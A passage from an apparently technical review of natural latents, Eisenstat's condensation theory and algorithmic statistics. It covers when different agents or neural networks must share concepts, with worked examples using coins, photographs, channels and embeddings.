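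An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the two statistics coincide, which is also when the three measures of shared information from the 1970s are equal. For the traffic cameras without labelling errors, the latent is "light vehicle, heavy vehicle or person". If X₁ and X₂ are independent, a constant satisfies both conditions, so an exact natural latent can be useless.

As with causal states, the agents must make the same predictions but can use different model families. After a first batch of flips, the agent that bets on heads by the rule (s+1)/(n+2) needs only s and n to predict the second batch. Its pair of counts therefore satisfies mediation, so the theorem applies to it.

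The same reasoning applies to Bob's neural network if its state after X₁ contains everything that affects its predictions for X₂. But then B is the network's whole internal state, so Alice learns only that her concept is some function of all the numbers in that state. She doesn't learn which function it is, or whether a few of the numbers are enough to determine her concept.

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why different minds might settle on natural latents without trying to communicate. An optimised predictor with a narrow internal channel would tend to pass on the smallest mediating variable, and an optimised reasoner that must work when some inputs are lost would tend to track what every input reveals. They offer this argument as an intuition, and the theorem assumes that Alice already has a natural latent.

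### Coins, a gas and a die

The paper's worked example is a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (for a coin, the side that came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority side of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it.

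Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves substantial uncertainty about the first batch's winner only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Those biases make up about 6% of the possible values, and for them the uncertainty is roughly one bit.

Wentworth and Lorell use the larger of the two redundancy errors for both, so their bound on the uncertainty about the majority side, given the bias, is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the errors separate tightens the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058, or 0.058 bits, an improvement they leave as an exercise. The true value is about 0.041 bits.

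The example illustrates only half of the definition, because the majority side is redundant but leaves most of the connection between the batches unexplained. The batches share about 3.9 bits, and 2.9 of those remain after we know the majority side of the first batch. For example, if the first batch has 900 heads, the other will have about 900 too, which we couldn't predict from the majority side alone.

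For a gas in equilibrium, X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. The two states are approximately independent given the temperature, and either one gives a very precise estimate of it, so Wentworth and Lorell expect the natural latent to be the temperature, or something equivalent to it. The states of a system at two distant times can also have a natural latent if part of the state stays the same while the rest gets thoroughly mixed.

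The die example first treats 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate observables, but the proven error bound grows with the number of observables. Grouping the rolls into two observables, the first 500 as X₁ and the last 500 as X₂, is better. The halves are independent given the bias, and they give nearly the same estimate of it.

The theorem requires more than "nearly the same estimate." The bias has endlessly many decimal places, and no finite number of rolls determines them all, so H(A | X₁) is infinite. Rounding the bias doesn't entirely solve this. If Alice rounds coarsely, both halves give the same rounded value, but they still share information about the digits she dropped. If she rounds finely enough to remove that shared information, the halves often give different values. More rolls don't help, because both estimates become more accurate at the same rate, and the rounding has to become finer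 as the errors shrink. The temperature of a gas has the same problem in principle, so although it is a good informal example of a shared concept, the theorem's guarantee for it is looser than the example suggests.

### Noisy latents, and a proof that had to be replaced

An earlier definition did allow latents that the observables don't determine. In it, redundancy means only that either observable gives all the information about the latent that both together would give:

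P(Λ | X₁) = P(Λ | X₂) = P(Λ | X₁, X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent of this kind *stochastic*. They call a latent *deterministic* if each observable determines it. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave an example of a stochastic latent that Wentworth and Lorell approved. Whether your bathroom mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples both depend on the temperature. If you know the temperature, looking at the mirror gives you almost no further information about your skin, and vice versa. Once you've seen the mirror, looking at your skin gives you almost no further information about the temperature. But even after looking at both, you don't know the exact temperature.

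Translation guarantees are weaker for stochastic latents. Adding an unrelated coin toss to a stochastic natural latent gives another one, so two of them need not be functions of each other. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell could guarantee only that Bob's latent contains all the information about the observables that Alice's does. They also had to assume that the two latents are independent given the observables, which Alice can ensure by resampling hers from its distribution given the observables. They later called this an "ugly and confusing caveat".

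*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* worked out the stricter definition, in which an observable "determines" a latent if it leaves almost no entropy in the latent. The remaining goal was to show that this definition loses nothing, because a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. In the exact case this is easy. The posterior for Λ is the same whether computed from X₁ or from X₂, so each observable determines it, and it also satisfies mediation. The approximate case was hard enough that a $500 bounty was offered for it in April 2025.

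On 22 August 2025 they announced a proof. If the stochastic latent had errors of at most ε, the deterministic one would have errors of at most about 9ε. In terms of the mirror, the proof begins by replacing the temperature T with a new variable T′, drawn at random from the probabilities of T given the mirror. By construction, your skin then adds nothing to what the mirror reveals about T′. The proof next looks for a variable at least as good as T′ that nobody could improve on one condition without making another worse. For such a variable, any two values that can occur with the same state of the mirror give identical probabilities for the mirror, so merging them does no harm. Once all such values have merged, the mirror determines what is left, which is roughly whether it is warm enough for the mirror to fog. (As another commenter noted, this works only if mirrors fog at about the temperatures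 where goose pimples change.)

The proof failed at the start because it relied on a false result, that redrawing a latent in this way increases its errors by only a limited factor. Wentworth had told a commenter that the redrawing step was "load bearing", because latents that couldn't be improved didn't always have the necessary structure. By then the September 2025 paper, which uses only deterministic latents, had been written on the assumption that this restriction would lose nothing. Wentworth and Lorell added a note to its announcement admitting a fatal flaw, and about a year after the first proof they announced a new one.

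The stricter definition covers approximate stochastic latents, but this is useful only when their errors are already small. The bias of a coin is a stochastic natural latent for two batches of 500 flips. Its redundancy error is about half a bit, because doubling the number of flips always adds about that much information about the bias. The factor of 9 in the first attempt would have raised this error to 4.5 bits, more than the 3.4 bits of information the batches share.

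### Condensation: many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable for a whole set of observables, but people use many concepts, each relevant to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, from a 2025 paper, models all of these concepts together.

Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer from notebooks tagged with the questions they bear on. A clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the only aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it helps to put the equations in their own notebook with both tags, because a visitor who asks about both subjects would otherwise get them twice.

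In the theory, the questions are observables X₁, …, Xₙ, and the notebooks are latent variables. There is one latent Y_S for each set S of observables, though most of them are usually empty. The latents attached to sets containing Xᵢ must together be enough to rebuild Xᵢ. For a group Q of observables, the *conditioned score* is

score(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T with T larger than S and containing it),

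where the sum runs over every S that overlaps Q. The conditioning reflects the fact that a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook has always fetched the more general ones too, so the specialised one can leave out anything they contain.

The score is never lower than H(X_Q), the entropy of the observables in Q, because the latents in the sum are enough to rebuild them. A model is perfect if its score equals H(X_Q) for every Q. This standard is much more demanding than that of ordinary compression, which only has to be efficient for all the data at once. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) compares compression to mashing everything together, and condensation to sorting it into droplets.

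### Four photographs

Suppose somebody takes four photographs in one city, the first two in one street and the last two in another. There are 4 possible cities (2 bits), and each street is one of 8 in that city (3 bits each). Every photograph shows which city and street it is from, plus one private detail worth 1 bit. The city, streets and private details are chosen independently, with all options equally likely. The photographs form two clusters within a larger one. The table gives the scores of four ways to organise the 12 bits.

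| Latents | Photo 1 | Photo 4 | Photos 1 and 2 | Photos 1 and 3 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file with everything | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Each photo stored separately | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Each photo stored as an addition to the earlier ones | 6 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| City, two streets, four details | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| *Entropy (lowest possible score)* | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 12 |

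Only the fourth model is perfect. It attaches the city to all four photographs, each street to its own pair and each detail to a single photograph. The first and third models are just as good for someone who wants all the data, and do worse only on questions about parts of it.

In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) compare similar models for 36 points in a plane. The points fall into four clusters of the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. A generator that turns one long random vector into all the points at once resembles the single file, and a model that predicts each point from the earlier ones resembles the third row. Their best model has latents for the group centres, the cluster centres and the shared shape. It isn't perfect, because a single point gives only a rough idea of where its cluster's centre is.

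The set a latent belongs to also matters. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which three words share a topic, either animals or tools, and each word is one of two from that topic. If the model attaches the topic to only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy of the topic. Answering a question about the first two words then takes 4 bits instead of 3.

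*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits the excess of any score into two parts, neither of which can be negative. Write Y_Q for all the latents that a question about Q requires. Then

score(Q) − H(X_Q) = [score(Q) − H(Y_Q)] + H(Y_Q | X_Q).

The bracket measures information that the latents duplicate. The last term measures information that a clerk fetches even though the observables in Q don't reveal it. When the photographs are in separate files, the clerk fetches 5 extra bits for a question about the first two, all of them duplicates, because each file repeats the city and street. When everything is in one file, the clerk fetches 6 extra bits for a question about the first photograph, all of them about the other photographs.

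### What two good models must share

A score is perfect only if both parts of the excess are zero. According to Gillen and Chiang's account of Eisenstat's theorem, this happens under two conditions. First, any single observable in a set must determine the latent attached to that set. Second, given the latents attached to larger sets containing S, the latent Y_S attached to S must be independent of all other latents except those attached to smaller sets inside S. The city and streets meet both conditions.

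Two perfect models of the same observables must then match cumulatively. For every set S, each model has a collection of latents attached to S or to larger sets containing it, and Alice's collection and Bob's are functions of each other. The individual latents need not match. If Alice labels a street by its position on a list for the city, and Bob labels it by a postcode that also identifies the city, Bob's label contains 2 bits that Alice's doesn't. The two labels carry the same information once the city is added to each.

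This again follows from the translation theorem, applied several times. Either photograph alone determines Alice's latents for the city and the first street. Bob's latents for each photograph can rebuild it, so they determine those latents of Alice's too. Bob's latents for photograph 1 and his latents for photograph 2 are independent given the latents the two sets share. The shared latents therefore mediate between the two sets, and Alice's latents are redundant across them, so Alice's latents must be a function of the shared ones.

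Condensation only partly answers the objection about the spinning gear. It separates concepts by the observables they bear on, so it distinguishes a city from a street. But it combines all latents attached to the same set of observables into one, so it can't separate the gear's speed from its temperature if every patch reveals both. It could separate them if the observables also included, say, a nearby pool of oil that has the gear's temperature but doesn't spin.

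### Natural latents as a special case

Gillen and Chiang proved in 2026 that every natural latent gives a condensation. Suppose Λ is an exact natural latent for X₁, …, Xₙ. Attach Λ to the set of all the observables, attach each Xᵢ to itself, and leave every other latent empty. The score for a group Q is then

score(Q) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ),

with the sum running over the observables in Q. By mediation, the sum equals H(X_Q | Λ), so the total is the joint entropy of Λ and X_Q. By redundancy, X_Q already determines Λ, so this is just H(X_Q), and the score is perfect. If Λ satisfies the two conditions only to within ε, the score is within 2ε of perfect.

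If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent, this construction turns the two latents into two perfect models. No set is larger than the set of all the observables, so the comparison for that set involves only the two natural latents, which must be functions of each other. Wentworth and Lorell's agreement result is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's.

The more general theory covers cases like the four photographs, which have no exact natural latent. Every photograph reveals the city, but knowing the city doesn't make them independent, because the first two also share a street. The city and both streets together do make them independent, but no single photograph reveals both streets. Gillen and Chiang proved that any good condensation contains a *weak* natural latent of this kind, which can be recovered after removing any one observable. It consists of all the latents attached to more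 than one observable, and here any three photographs are enough to recover it. Groups with no further structure inside them have ordinary natural latents, such as the city for photographs 1 and 3, or the city and the street for photographs 1 and 2.

### When no model is perfect

Demski points out that some data have no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. One example is two fair coin tosses and a record of whether they match. Each of the three variables has 1 bit of entropy, and any two together have 2 bits, as do all three. A perfect model would hold 2 bits in total, and any two variables would require all of it, so nothing could belong to one variable alone. Every bit would then belong to at least two variables, so the three questions about single variables would take at least 4 bits in total, but perfection requires that they take only 3.

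Two imperfect models of these tosses can be equally good and still disagree about whether the tosses share a concept. Alice could attach the first toss to itself and the match, and the second toss to itself and the match. She would have no concept that the two tosses share, and would use 1 bit more than necessary for a question about the match but nothing extra for any other question. Bob could instead attach the first toss to both tosses, and the match to itself and the second toss. He would have a concept that the two tosses share, and would use 1 bit more than necessary for questions about the second toss.

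Eisenstat's main theorem covers imperfect models by adding up the errors in the argument about overlapping collections. Alice's remaining uncertainty about her latent, given some of Bob's, is at most the sum of two kinds of error: how far each of Bob's collections fails to determine her latent, and how dependent the collections remain once their overlap is known. Alice may also use a few more of Bob's latents than in the exact theorem, to catch information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts. For the tosses, these errors are as large as the concepts, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

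Requiring a low score also rules out some concepts people would want to keep. Demski proposes a coin's bias as the natural latent to attach to all its tosses. For the bag with the 80% and 20% coins, the coin's identity takes 1 bit and each toss takes another 0.72. A question about a single toss therefore takes 1.72 bits, but would take only 1 in a model with no concept of a coin. The concept reduces the total only for questions about four or more tosses.

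Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, therefore proposed a different standard, *almost perfect condensation*, which does not use a score. It limits the number of latents and requires each one to be nearly recoverable from any group that contains more than a certain number of its observables, given the latents attached to larger sets. For example, if a coin is tossed a thousand times, its identity easily meets the recoverability requirement because any hundred tosses leave almost no doubt about it. Latents must also be nearly independent given the ones that link them. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* derives the recoverability and independence requirements from low scores, but low scores follow from those requirements only if the latents can be recovered from even small groups of observables.

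In Eisenstat's example, each observation is the sum of one roll each of two dice, drawn from a set of several biased dice. No single sum determines either bias. But if each die contributes to enough of the sums, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the biases form an almost perfect condensation. The latents of two such models match one to one if each model's latents belong to clearly different sets of observables. Without that separation, each latent is only a function of a small number of the other model's latents.

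That weaker kind of agreement may be common. Eisenstat considers a random walk, which moves up or down by one unit at each step. Alice remembers its position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on, while Bob does the same with slightly different dividing points. Both models satisfy the independence condition exactly, but none of Alice's variables has to match any single one of Bob's. She can still estimate each of hers fairly well from a few of his, because the walk can't go far between neighbouring dividing points. Eisenstat expects the same in a picture of a tree. The position of the trunk and the shape of a branch are concepts at different scales, but the scales are too close for anyone to recover one without some information about the other.

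## 2024 to 2026: what noise and disagreement do to shared concepts

The translation theorem is exact only if Alice has an exact natural latent and the two agents make identical predictions. Noise rules out an exact latent, and agents with different experience will rarely make identical predictions.

### The price of noise

A series of LessWrong posts from June and July 2026, beginning with *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents*, connects the errors of a natural latent to measures of common information from the 1970s. A latent with no mediation error satisfies Wyner's condition, and a latent with no redundancy error can carry no information about the observables beyond the Gács–Körner variable.

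The posts give an example, much like the earlier pair of noisy bits, in which 1% noise rules out an exact natural latent. The useful question is therefore how small the errors of an approximate latent can be.

The posts answer it with an identity that holds for any two observables and any latent Λ. They measure redundancy error in the older, stochastic way, as the information that one observable would add about Λ to someone who already had the other:

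I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ;X₁ | X₂) = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂ | Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error. The last term on the right is the mediation error, and the other two give the amount by which the latent's information about the observables exceeds what the observables share. To prove the identity, start with what both observables reveal about Λ. This is what X₂ reveals plus what X₁ adds, so

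I(Λ;X₁ | X₂) = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(Λ;X₂).

Next, count what X₁ and Λ together reveal about X₂, taking them in either order:

I(X₁;X₂) + I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂ | Λ).

Adding the two equations cancels I(Λ;X₂) and leaves the identity.

If the latent must explain the whole connection, its smallest possible total redundancy error is therefore Wyner's common information minus the mutual information. For two bits that disagree 1% of the time, this minimum is 0.07 bits. For two normal signals with the same correlation, 0.98, it is 0.99 bits, or about half a bit per signal.

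The half bit is the information that a second, equally good reading adds to an estimate, as with the two batches of coin flips. As two normal signals become more alike, the penalty rises towards half a bit per signal, and it drops to zero only when they are identical. For bits, the penalty falls smoothly to zero as disagreements become rarer. The posts suggest that this may be partly why minds and living things rely on discrete codes, such as language and the genetic code.

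A latent that leaves some of the connection unexplained can be easier to read from each signal. For normal signals with correlation ρ, if the latent leaves m bits unexplained, the larger of its two redundancy errors is at least

½ log₂ [(1+ρ)/(1+c)], where c = √(1 − 2^(−2m)).

Here c is the correlation at which two normal signals would share m bits. The formula combines the identity with Sula and Gastpar's result on how much shorter Wyner's variable can be if it leaves a little dependence. With ρ = 0.98, the signals share 2.33 bits, and the best possible latents have these errors:

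| Connection left unexplained (bits) | Redundancy error for each signal (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 2.33 (blank latent) | 0 |

The first small allowance for error helps most. No latent for these signals can have both kinds of error below 0.20 bits, but one with errors of that size still explains 2.13 of the 2.33 bits they share. Noise does the most damage to concepts that connect weakly related things. If the correlation is only 0.5, the smallest equal errors fall to 0.085 bits each, but the signals share only 0.21 bits, so the latent explains just 0.12.

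When the signals have several features, the best latent concentrates on those with the strongest correlations. For example, two observers' impressions of an object might have correlations of 0.95 for its position, 0.6 for its colour and 0.2 for its texture, with the features independent. If a latent may leave 0.17 bits unexplained, the best one reduces the remaining correlation for position and colour to 0.3 and ignores texture. If it may leave 0.84 bits unexplained, the best one ignores colour as well. The posts predict that as two observers move apart, their shared concepts will lose features one at a time instead of gradually blurring.

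The identity holds for every distribution, but the table and the prediction depend on the signals being normally distributed. The author admits that the world is not even approximately normal.

### A channel that copies or scrambles

Disagreement between the agents can damage shared concepts much more than noise does. Wentworth's June 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, gives a counterexample showing that agents with similar predictions need not have similar natural latents.

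Someone sends a random string of a million bits, X₁, through a channel, and X₂ comes out. The channel either copies the string perfectly or outputs an unrelated random string. Alice is nearly certain that it copies, giving the alternative a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, while Bob gives copying that same probability.

Alice gives each matching pair of strings a probability 2⁵⁰ times as high as Bob does, and Bob gives each non-matching pair a probability higher than Alice's by the same factor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is therefore about 50 bits in either direction, which seems small beside two million bits of data.

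For Alice, the string X₁ is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, the input determines it, and given the output, the average uncertainty about it is only 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a blank latent is natural, because under his beliefs the two strings share only about a billionth of a bit. So Alice has a million-bit concept that Bob lacks. Making the string longer and the rare case rarer makes both latents arbitrarily accurate, while the gap between them grows exponentially relative to the divergence.

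### Latents that survive the disagreement

Wentworth noticed that each agent also has other natural latents, some of which match better. To construct one by resampling, the agent draws a new value for each observable from its probabilities given all the other observables, and the new values together form the latent. Alice's latent then nearly always contains the two strings. Bob's is nearly always random noise, with a tiny chance of containing one of them. The agents still disagree about which values the latent will take, but if both are told its value, their predictions for the strings differ by only about 100 bits on average, instead of a million.

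In July 2024, Wentworth showed that some guarantee of this kind always holds. If P and Q are the agents' predictions for n observables, their models of the observables differ by D(P‖Q). Each redrawn value adds at most the same amount again, so the two agents' readings of a given latent value differ on average by at most

(n + 1) · D(P‖Q).

The bound allows 150 bits for the channel. For a photograph of 10,000 pixels with the same divergence of 50 bits, it allows about 500,000 bits, which is too loose to guarantee much. Wentworth called the bound mediocre, expected that someone could improve it, and suggested applying it to only a few variables at a time.

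For the channel, an even simpler latent works for both agents. Its value is the message if the two strings match and the word "scrambled" if they don't. Either string alone leaves less than a trillionth of a bit of uncertainty about this latent, whichever agent does the calculation, and the strings are almost exactly independent given its value. Alice and Bob share this concept even though she expects to read a message and he expects to read "scrambled". Bob's blank latent was just as good by his own standards because an average in bits lets him ignore anything he thinks will almost never happen. It doesn't work for Alice because she thinks the strings will almost always match.

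A theorem from August 2024 suggests how an agent might avoid such fragile latents. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* considers an agent that is unsure which of several distributions is right and averages them with weights α₁, α₂ and so on. If a latent has redundancy error ε under the average, its redundancy error under distribution j is at most ε/αⱼ, because the error under the average is at least the weighted average of the separate errors. The same bound holds for mediation error if slightly changing the weights would not change that error.

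In the channel example, Alice's latent X₁ has an error of about a billionth of a bit, but dividing that by the weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a million bits. That is its error if the channel scrambles, since the output then reveals nothing about the input. A latent that stays natural when the weights vary widely does not have this weakness. Wentworth had in mind concepts like redness, which should apply equally to a marker and a car. A reader offered the example of a trading firm that averages several models of the stock market. If some "market factors" remain a natural latent however the firm weights its models, then every model must account for those factors, even one that an intern wrote hastily.

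### Should a new theory change the concepts?

Several readers of the counterexample doubted that anything needed fixing. One compared it to a short scientific paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. The abstract contains very few bits, but reading it may rightly change which concepts a researcher uses. Another expected such jumps wherever a system is near a phase change. A third argued that a sensible agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each, instead of finding one latent for the mixture.

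These readers have a good point about the word "similar". Matching strings are 2^1,000,000 times as likely from a copying channel as from a scrambling one, so a single transmission would overwhelm either agent's prior. If the channel doesn't change, the two would agree about every later message. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with their average, is at most 1 bit. For Alice and Bob it is almost exactly 1, so by that measure they disagree almost as much as two agents can. Wentworth considered another measure but preferred to keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it fits the rest of the theory and its links with thermodynamics.

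The Kullback–Leibler divergence also caused a problem in the earlier, failed proof about redrawing a latent. That proof measured errors under the original distribution but required a bound under the redrawn one, which can give far more weight to combinations that were originally rare. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* replaces that result with one that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

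Still, the readers' defence helps only if both agents see the decisive evidence. An AI might have seen it when the people trying to interpret the AI have not, and they would then lack the concept they were looking for.

### Networks that agree on every likely answer

Neural networks can have different internal representations even when the divergence between their predictions is close to zero. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied networks that turn an input x into a list of M numbers f(x), called its *embedding*, and also assign a list of M numbers g(y) to each possible label or next word y. The network's probabilities are

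p(y | x) = exp[f(x)·g(y)] / Σ exp[f(x)·g(y′)],

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Many image classifiers and language models end with a step of this form.

For a fixed set of labels, this is an exponential family with the embedding as its parameter. If the embeddings and the label vectors both vary in all M dimensions, the probabilities determine the embedding, so the embedding is a minimal sufficient statistic of the input for the label. If two such networks give the same probabilities, their embeddings are therefore functions of each other. Earlier researchers had proved that the function is always linear, which makes it easy to find.

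Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks whose probabilities are nearly, but not exactly, the same can have embeddings that are not linearly related. In their construction, the label vectors point in different directions and all have length r, and each input's embedding lies closest to the vector for its most likely label. A second network assigns the same vectors to the labels in a different order, and its embeddings are rearranged to match. As r grows, both networks become nearly certain of the same label for every input, so the divergence between them approaches zero. But the embeddings don't change as r grows, and no linear function turns one set into the other.

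In a simulation, raising r from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a standard score for linear similarity, which is 1 for linearly related embeddings, never rose above 0.001. Two networks can therefore get arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still arrange their concepts differently.

The cause is similar to that in the channel example. The order of the labels affects only the probabilities of wrong answers, such as the probabilities of "ship" and "horse" for a picture that is almost certainly a truck. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives these almost no weight. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance, which compares the networks' log-probabilities for all labels without weighting them by the labels' probabilities. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, where 0 means they match, is at most 2Mε, where M is the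 embedding dimension. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), so a network with a thousand-dimensional embedding would need a distance below 0.0005.

The group also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with embeddings of only two dimensions. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had nearly equal losses on test images (1.19 and 1.18) but a linear similarity of only 0.55. Their divergence was about 1.1, however, so the pair is a better example of similar performance than of nearly identical predictions. Both networks still grouped the trucks together, and they had much the same categories but differed in which ones were neighbours.

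The researchers trained up to twenty networks at each of five widths on an artificial task with points in a plane. Wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar embeddings. This is encouraging for larger models, but the theorem does not explain why width should help.

### Shortest programs instead of probabilities

Wentworth and Lorell have another version of natural latents that does not use probability distributions, so the agents do not need to agree on one. It concerns *Solomonoff inductors*, ideal agents that no real computer could run. They consider every program that could have produced their data and favour the shorter ones.

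In Wentworth and Lorell's story, one inductor walks into a foreign bar, points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender, also an inductor, pours another drink of the kind the customer expected. Neither has taught the other the category with thousands of labelled examples, so they must already have grouped the drinks in roughly the same way.

Each drink is a string of data xᵢ, which both agents have seen. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. A latent is now also a string, and the two conditions become:

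- *Mediation*: Λ, together with a separate string for each drink, is nearly the shortest description of all the drinks at once.
- *Redundancy*: for every drink taken alone, Λ′, together with a separate string, is nearly the shortest description of that drink.

A complete description of all the drinks satisfies mediation, and a blank string satisfies redundancy. If Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, then

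K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x stands for all the data and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". A short program can therefore compute Λ′ from Λ. If each agent has a string that satisfies both conditions, short programs translate between them in both directions.

One reviewer pointed out that the original account includes no rigorous example. In a simple one, every xᵢ consists of the same million random bits followed by a million random bits of its own. The shared block satisfies both conditions, since any description of several strings should store it once, and any description of one string has to include it.

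In this setting, the channel doesn't stop Alice and Bob from choosing the same latent. If they both see two matching strings, storing the message once instead of twice saves a million bits. Even if Bob gives copying a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, that adds only about 50 bits to his description. If the strings are unrelated, they have no shared content worth storing.

Wentworth has described this version as robust to disagreement about the observables. A commenter objected that it assumes both agents have seen the same data, and the objection seems right. Alice and Bob disagreed about what would come out of the channel, and showing them both the output ends that disagreement under ordinary probability too. The new version does handle differences in background knowledge and programming language, by adding to the error the length of whatever one agent would need to imitate the other. But it covers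 only concepts for data both agents have, and leaves open what happens when only one has seen the evidence.

The logarithm in the bound also matters for small concepts. For a million bits of data, it is about 20 bits before multiplying by the unknown constant. The theorem is therefore useful for a concept that takes thousands of bits to describe, but it guarantees nothing about a one-bit concept, such as which of two coins somebody drew from a bag.

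### What algorithmic minimal statistics contain

The same reviewer remarked that these ideas resemble *algorithmic statistics*, a field that grew out of Andrei Kolmogorov's work in the 1970s. Researchers in this field look for the model that best explains a single string of data, without assuming a model family. This would remove the dependence on a model family, which has limited sufficient statistics since Fisher, but the minimal statistics have a strange property.

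Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, take a model of a string x to be a finite set A that contains x. One can then describe x by describing A and giving the position of x in it. The set is an *algorithmic sufficient statistic* if this two-part description is about as short as any description of x:

C(A) + log₂ |A| ≈ C(x),

where C is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity and |A| is the number of strings in the set. A *minimal* one is the simplest such set. For example, suppose x records 1,000 tosses of the 80% coin, of which 800 landed heads. The set of all sequences with 800 heads in 1,000 tosses takes only a few dozen bits to describe, and picking out one sequence takes another 717. This is the algorithmic counterpart of recording the number of heads.

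Nikolay Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi found that one kind of model is at least as good as any other. These models are built by running all programs of at most m bits in parallel, listing their outputs as they appear, and splitting the list into blocks whose sizes are decreasing powers of two. A list of 13 strings, for example, would be split into blocks of 8, 4 and 1. The block that contains x is a model of x. For every model of x, some value of m gives a block that fits x as well and is no more complex, apart from terms of order log n, where n is the length of x.

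Such a block contains essentially the same information as a single number, the count of strings that programs up to a certain length can produce. Knowing this number is equivalent to knowing which programs of that length eventually halt, which no algorithm can work out in general. The number is the same for every x, so, as Vereshchagin and Shen remark, finding a good model seems to provide no specific information about the data.

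The finding has limits. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models and initial segments of the Halting sequence* (2009) shows that a minimal sufficient statistic can also carry information unrelated to halting. More importantly, for most strings the minimal model is so simple that all its content, including the number of heads, fits within the logarithmic error. Strings that need a complex model already contain a lot of information about halting, and they are extremely rare. A simple random process produces a string whose model must be d bits more complex than the process itself with probability at most 2⁻ᵈ, apart from logarithmic terms.

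The finding mostly does not apply to the Solomonoff version of natural latents, because the two theories keep different information. In the example with the repeated block, a minimal model of all the data is the set of all collections in which every string starts with the same million bits. This model takes very few bits to describe and treats the contents of the block as noise. The natural latent is the block itself, because it is information that several strings share, however random it looks. Since a short program can compute the latent from any one of the strings, the latent can't contain much information about halting unless every string does.

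Halting still matters for translation between agents, because the theorem guarantees a short program but doesn't limit how long it runs. For instance, one can recover a shortest program for x from x and a few stored bits, which give the program's length and its place in the order in which programs of that length halt with output x. One runs all programs of that length in parallel until the right one halts. No computable function of the length of x bounds how long this could take, so people could have such a translator for an AI's concepts and never get an answer from it.

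Algorithmic statisticians partly solve a related problem by allowing only programs that halt on every input. A model is called *strong* if a short program of this kind can compute it from the data. Vereshchagin and Shen's longer survey, *Algorithmic statistics: forty years later* (2016), includes a theorem that such a program can also compute a strong minimal sufficient statistic from any other sufficient statistic, which is close to the classical definition of minimality. But for some strings, the only strong models are extremely simple ones that fit badly and the trivial model that contains only the string itself.

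## 2024 to 2026: what trained networks represent and whether they agree

The theorems about shared concepts describe ideal agents, so researchers need experiments to find out whether they also describe real neural networks. Some test whether a network trained to predict holds a minimal sufficient statistic of the past. Others test whether separately trained networks represent things the same way, and networks could pass either test but fail the other.

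### The ideal observer's beliefs

Nobody can calculate the minimal sufficient statistic of ordinary text. Researchers therefore train networks on hidden Markov processes, for which they can. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a *belief state*, a list η of probabilities for the machine's current hidden state. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities that the machine emits x while moving from one hidden state to another. After the symbol x, the belief state becomes

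η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

If different belief states always give different predictions for the future, the belief state carries the same information as the causal state.

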